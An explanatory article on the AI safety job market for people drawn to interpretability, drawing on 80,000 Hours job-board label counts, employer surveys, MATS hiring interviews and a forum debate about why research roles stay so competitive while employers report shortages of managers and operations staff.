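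### Looking for interpretability on the board

The job board has no filter for interpretability. Users can filter by problem, skill, employer, location, experience and a few other things, but the problem label for AI work, "AI safety & policy", covers both technical research and governance. Only the skill labels separate the two, and they do so roughly. 80,000 Hours also offers to match users with roles that suit their background.

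At the end of August 2026, AE Studio, a software company that funds alignment research through its commercial work, advertised for an alignment scientist. In 80,000 Hours' data, the job has the labels "AI safety & policy", "Research" and "Software engineering". Someone filtering by label couldn't tell which research agenda the scientist would work on.

A text search gets closer, since users can put a word in quotation marks to find exact matches. But searching for "interpretability" will also return listings that mention the word only in passing, and will miss interpretability jobs described in other words.

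The broad labels also limit what can be learned by counting jobs. An outside analyst obtained data from 80,000 Hours on 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, and counted the skill labels that staff had given them, of which a posting can have several. Research was the most common, at 43%, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%), information security (19%) and management (14%). The operations figure is too high, because until mid-2024 that label also covered strategy.

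The mix varied a lot between employers:

| Type of employer | Postings | Most common skill labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

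These four types account for 1,700 postings, less than half the total, because the analyst sorted employers by simple rules and left out many small companies. One employer, the UK AI Security Institute, posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs. Only about 12% of the other public-sector jobs had the software engineering label. In a separate look at 349 leadership roles, the analyst found that just over half had the management label and only 9% had the research label.

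An interpretability job would probably have the research label, and perhaps the software engineering label. The board had 362 postings with both, but many jobs in evaluations, control or robustness would have both labels too. The analysis therefore can't show even roughly how many openings were in interpretability.

Even an accurate count would measure only openings, and a rough version of them, since one advertisement can cover several hires and organisations fill many posts without advertising. What one more applicant adds depends on who else has applied. Suppose applicants' ability follows an exponential distribution with mean *q*, so that a few are far better than most, and the employer always hires the best of *N* applicants. The expected ability of the person hired, and the gain from one more applicant, are then

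$$E_N=q\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right),\qquad E_{N+1}-E_N=\frac{q}{N+1}$$

An eleventh applicant adds *q*/11, while a 301st adds *q*/301, about 27 times less. Two skills could therefore appear in the same number of postings and still differ that much in how useful another applicant would be. For information security, there is some evidence on both demand and supply. Nearly half the postings from AI companies have that label, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, found very few programmes that train people for AI security.

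### What employers said they lacked

In 2025, Todd and Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working to make AGI go well. They asked who the leaders expected to hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, a short newsletter by Barnes, lists four kinds of people employers struggled to hire: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already know the AI field.

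That list includes no research agendas, so interpretability isn't on it. This is weak evidence that employers have enough people for interpretability, because the newsletter doesn't report how many leaders gave each answer or how many of them run research teams.

The leaders recommended BlueDot's introductory courses more than any other training. The Talos Fellowship came second and MATS third, followed by fellowships from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, one such course or fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background to get a job. A programmer may therefore be able to move into operations or policy sooner than into interpretability or other technical research.

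Barnes returned to the subject in January 2026, after talking to Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes a need for research managers, executives who have run teams of 30 or more, founders, mid-career professionals and people happy to do support work. Research managers are hard to find partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The job doesn't require being a great researcher, and experience as a project manager or executive coach can be enough.

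Barnes also spoke favourably of interpretability. According to the newsletter, a lot of money is available for people who start organisations, especially for-profit ones in interpretability and security. That advice is for founders, though, and a field can have money for new companies while its existing teams reject most applicants.

### Todd's advice in 2026

In May 2026, Todd gave an interview to 80,000 Hours about a new book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. The organisation had announced the book as a complete revision of its existing career guide, with a big new section on AI. Todd said that most of the book is a general method for choosing a career, and that relatively little of it is Todd's own guesses about the best problems to work on.

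Todd said more technical researchers "would still be great". But when 80,000 Hours asks organisations about their biggest shortages, many name operations, which includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Todd called communications another huge bottleneck and said there was still a huge need for people in policy and government. Todd thinks it is very possible to get into these kinds of work within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

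A shortage of operations staff doesn't mean that the field has all the technical staff it needs. One of Todd's examples is METR, a nonprofit that measures how close AI is to automating AI research. It had about 30 projects it wanted to do but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. To do more, it needs technical people who could earn huge salaries making AI more capable.

Todd recommends the same steps to researchers and everyone else entering the field: learn the basics, choose a broad kind of work, talk to people at organisations that do it, apply widely and make something to show employers. He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive. He advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or to help from the job they already have.

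How much time to spend learning depends partly on age. Todd thinks someone ten years into a government career may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Young people may therefore do better to prepare for AGI arriving somewhat later, even though they risk being too late, while established people can focus on the next few years.

80,000 Hours makes a longer case for management and operations in a 2026 career review on scaling organisations. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risk in the coming years, and the organisations they would fund need people who can help them grow. In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, employers said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. One expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers,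 because fewer people want the job.

The staff also say that when experienced professionals get rejected for jobs that seem to fit them, it's often because they haven't shown that they know enough about AI safety or the employer's priorities. A chief operating officer may have to set a budget around forecasts of AI progress, or decide which donors to approach, and employers don't want to teach the necessary background from scratch. Some organisations have promoted junior staff instead. One expert would accept a candidate with several years less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

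### If the field needs people, why does it turn so many away?

Nick (2026) wrote in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that every role on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. To Nick, this didn't look like neglect. Nick asked why the organisations don't create more jobs if these problems are urgent and they have the money.

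Barnes gave two reasons. Applicants with great credentials often lack the skills and knowledge of the field that a role requires, and organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people. Barnes added that many useful jobs are outside the effective altruism organisations where competition is fiercest.

Nick wasn't satisfied, and argued that if an employer has 300 good applicants and can wait for a perfect fit, there is a surplus of candidates. When technology companies urgently wanted staff during the pandemic, they hired people who weren't quite ready and trained them. Nick also asked why, if managers are the bottleneck, more of the available money wasn't going into management and training.

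Interviews by MATS Research in late 2025 back up much of what Barnes said. John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, and they look for applicants who have worked with a trusted colleague. More money doesn't fix this quickly, because senior researchers take years to train. In some large organisations, though, bureaucratic limits on headcount were the obstacle, even where teams had room to grow.

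Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That is more than three times the 620 people working in technical safety in the 2025 headcount. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty. If most of the fellows look for research jobs, strong candidates will be rejected no matter how badly the field needs senior staff.

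Counting applicants can also make a shortage look like a surplus. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes anecdotal reports that many generalist jobs, such as those in operations, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. In such cases, *N* in the model above should be the number of people the employer would seriously consider, which might be three rather than 300.

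However, the requirements may be too strict. One commenter on Nick's post, who had talked to many mid-career professionals, argued that organisations overvalue experience within the movement and pass over people who have held jobs with more responsibility elsewhere. If so, employers are causing part of the shortage they complain about. Employers probably also reject some people who would have been good, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well.

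These sources are less independent than they look. Kidd was behind the January newsletter and advised on the MATS report, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking. The employer surveys are separate evidence, but they mostly support the claim about managers and operations staff, not the one about junior researchers.

Barnes is probably right about the hiring, but Nick still has a point about the message. Another commenter compared it to a restaurant advertising its tacos all over the city without saying that it only has enough for 50 customers. "We need more people" is true of senior managers, but a new graduate could easily take it to mean that jobs are waiting. In its career review on scaling, 80,000 Hours partly addresses Nick's other complaint by trying to recruit the managers who would let organisations hire more juniors.

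### What follows for someone drawn to interpretability

Most of this advice is based on people's role and experience rather than on research agendas such as mechanistic interpretability. Someone could follow 80,000 Hours' recommendations by managing an interpretability team's research, running its operations or starting an interpretability company. A new graduate who switches from interpretability to control would be following Nanda's advice to people without a preference, but would still be competing for one of the few places under a senior researcher.

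None of the surveys or interviews compares the shortage of mentors in interpretability with the shortage in other agendas, so they don't show whether that graduate would find supervision more easily in control.

In the MATS interviews, employers said they currently prefer people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. They expect to need fewer juniors for that work within two to five years because AI will do more of it. Most of the technical organisations also expect people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. For a beginner in interpretability, robustness or scalable oversight, learning to choose good questions may therefore matter more than getting faster at experiments.

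Founding an organisation is another option for researchers with unusual ideas. In a later podcast episode, Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving described a programme that gives new AI safety nonprofits between $200,000 and $2 million before they have any results. 80,000 Hours' summary lists the gaps Nadeau most wants filled, including independent checks on AI companies' safety claims, research on aligning far more powerful systems, and tools that speed up the whole field. The alignment research could include interpretability. The list shows what Coefficient Giving would like to fund, not how 80,000 Hours ranks research agendas.

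The case for moving into governance is stronger for some technical people than for others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* roughly estimates that only several hundred people a year finish governance fellowships, which means far fewer newcomers enter through them than through technical research. Employers also seem to want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, though there is little public evidence on what governance organisations need. In the MATS interviews, employers said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and can't learn it from reading alone. A programmer who would enjoy an internship in a congressional office may have a better chance there than in a research fellowship with thousands of applicants. But these surveys give someone who would hate that internship little reason to leave interpretability.
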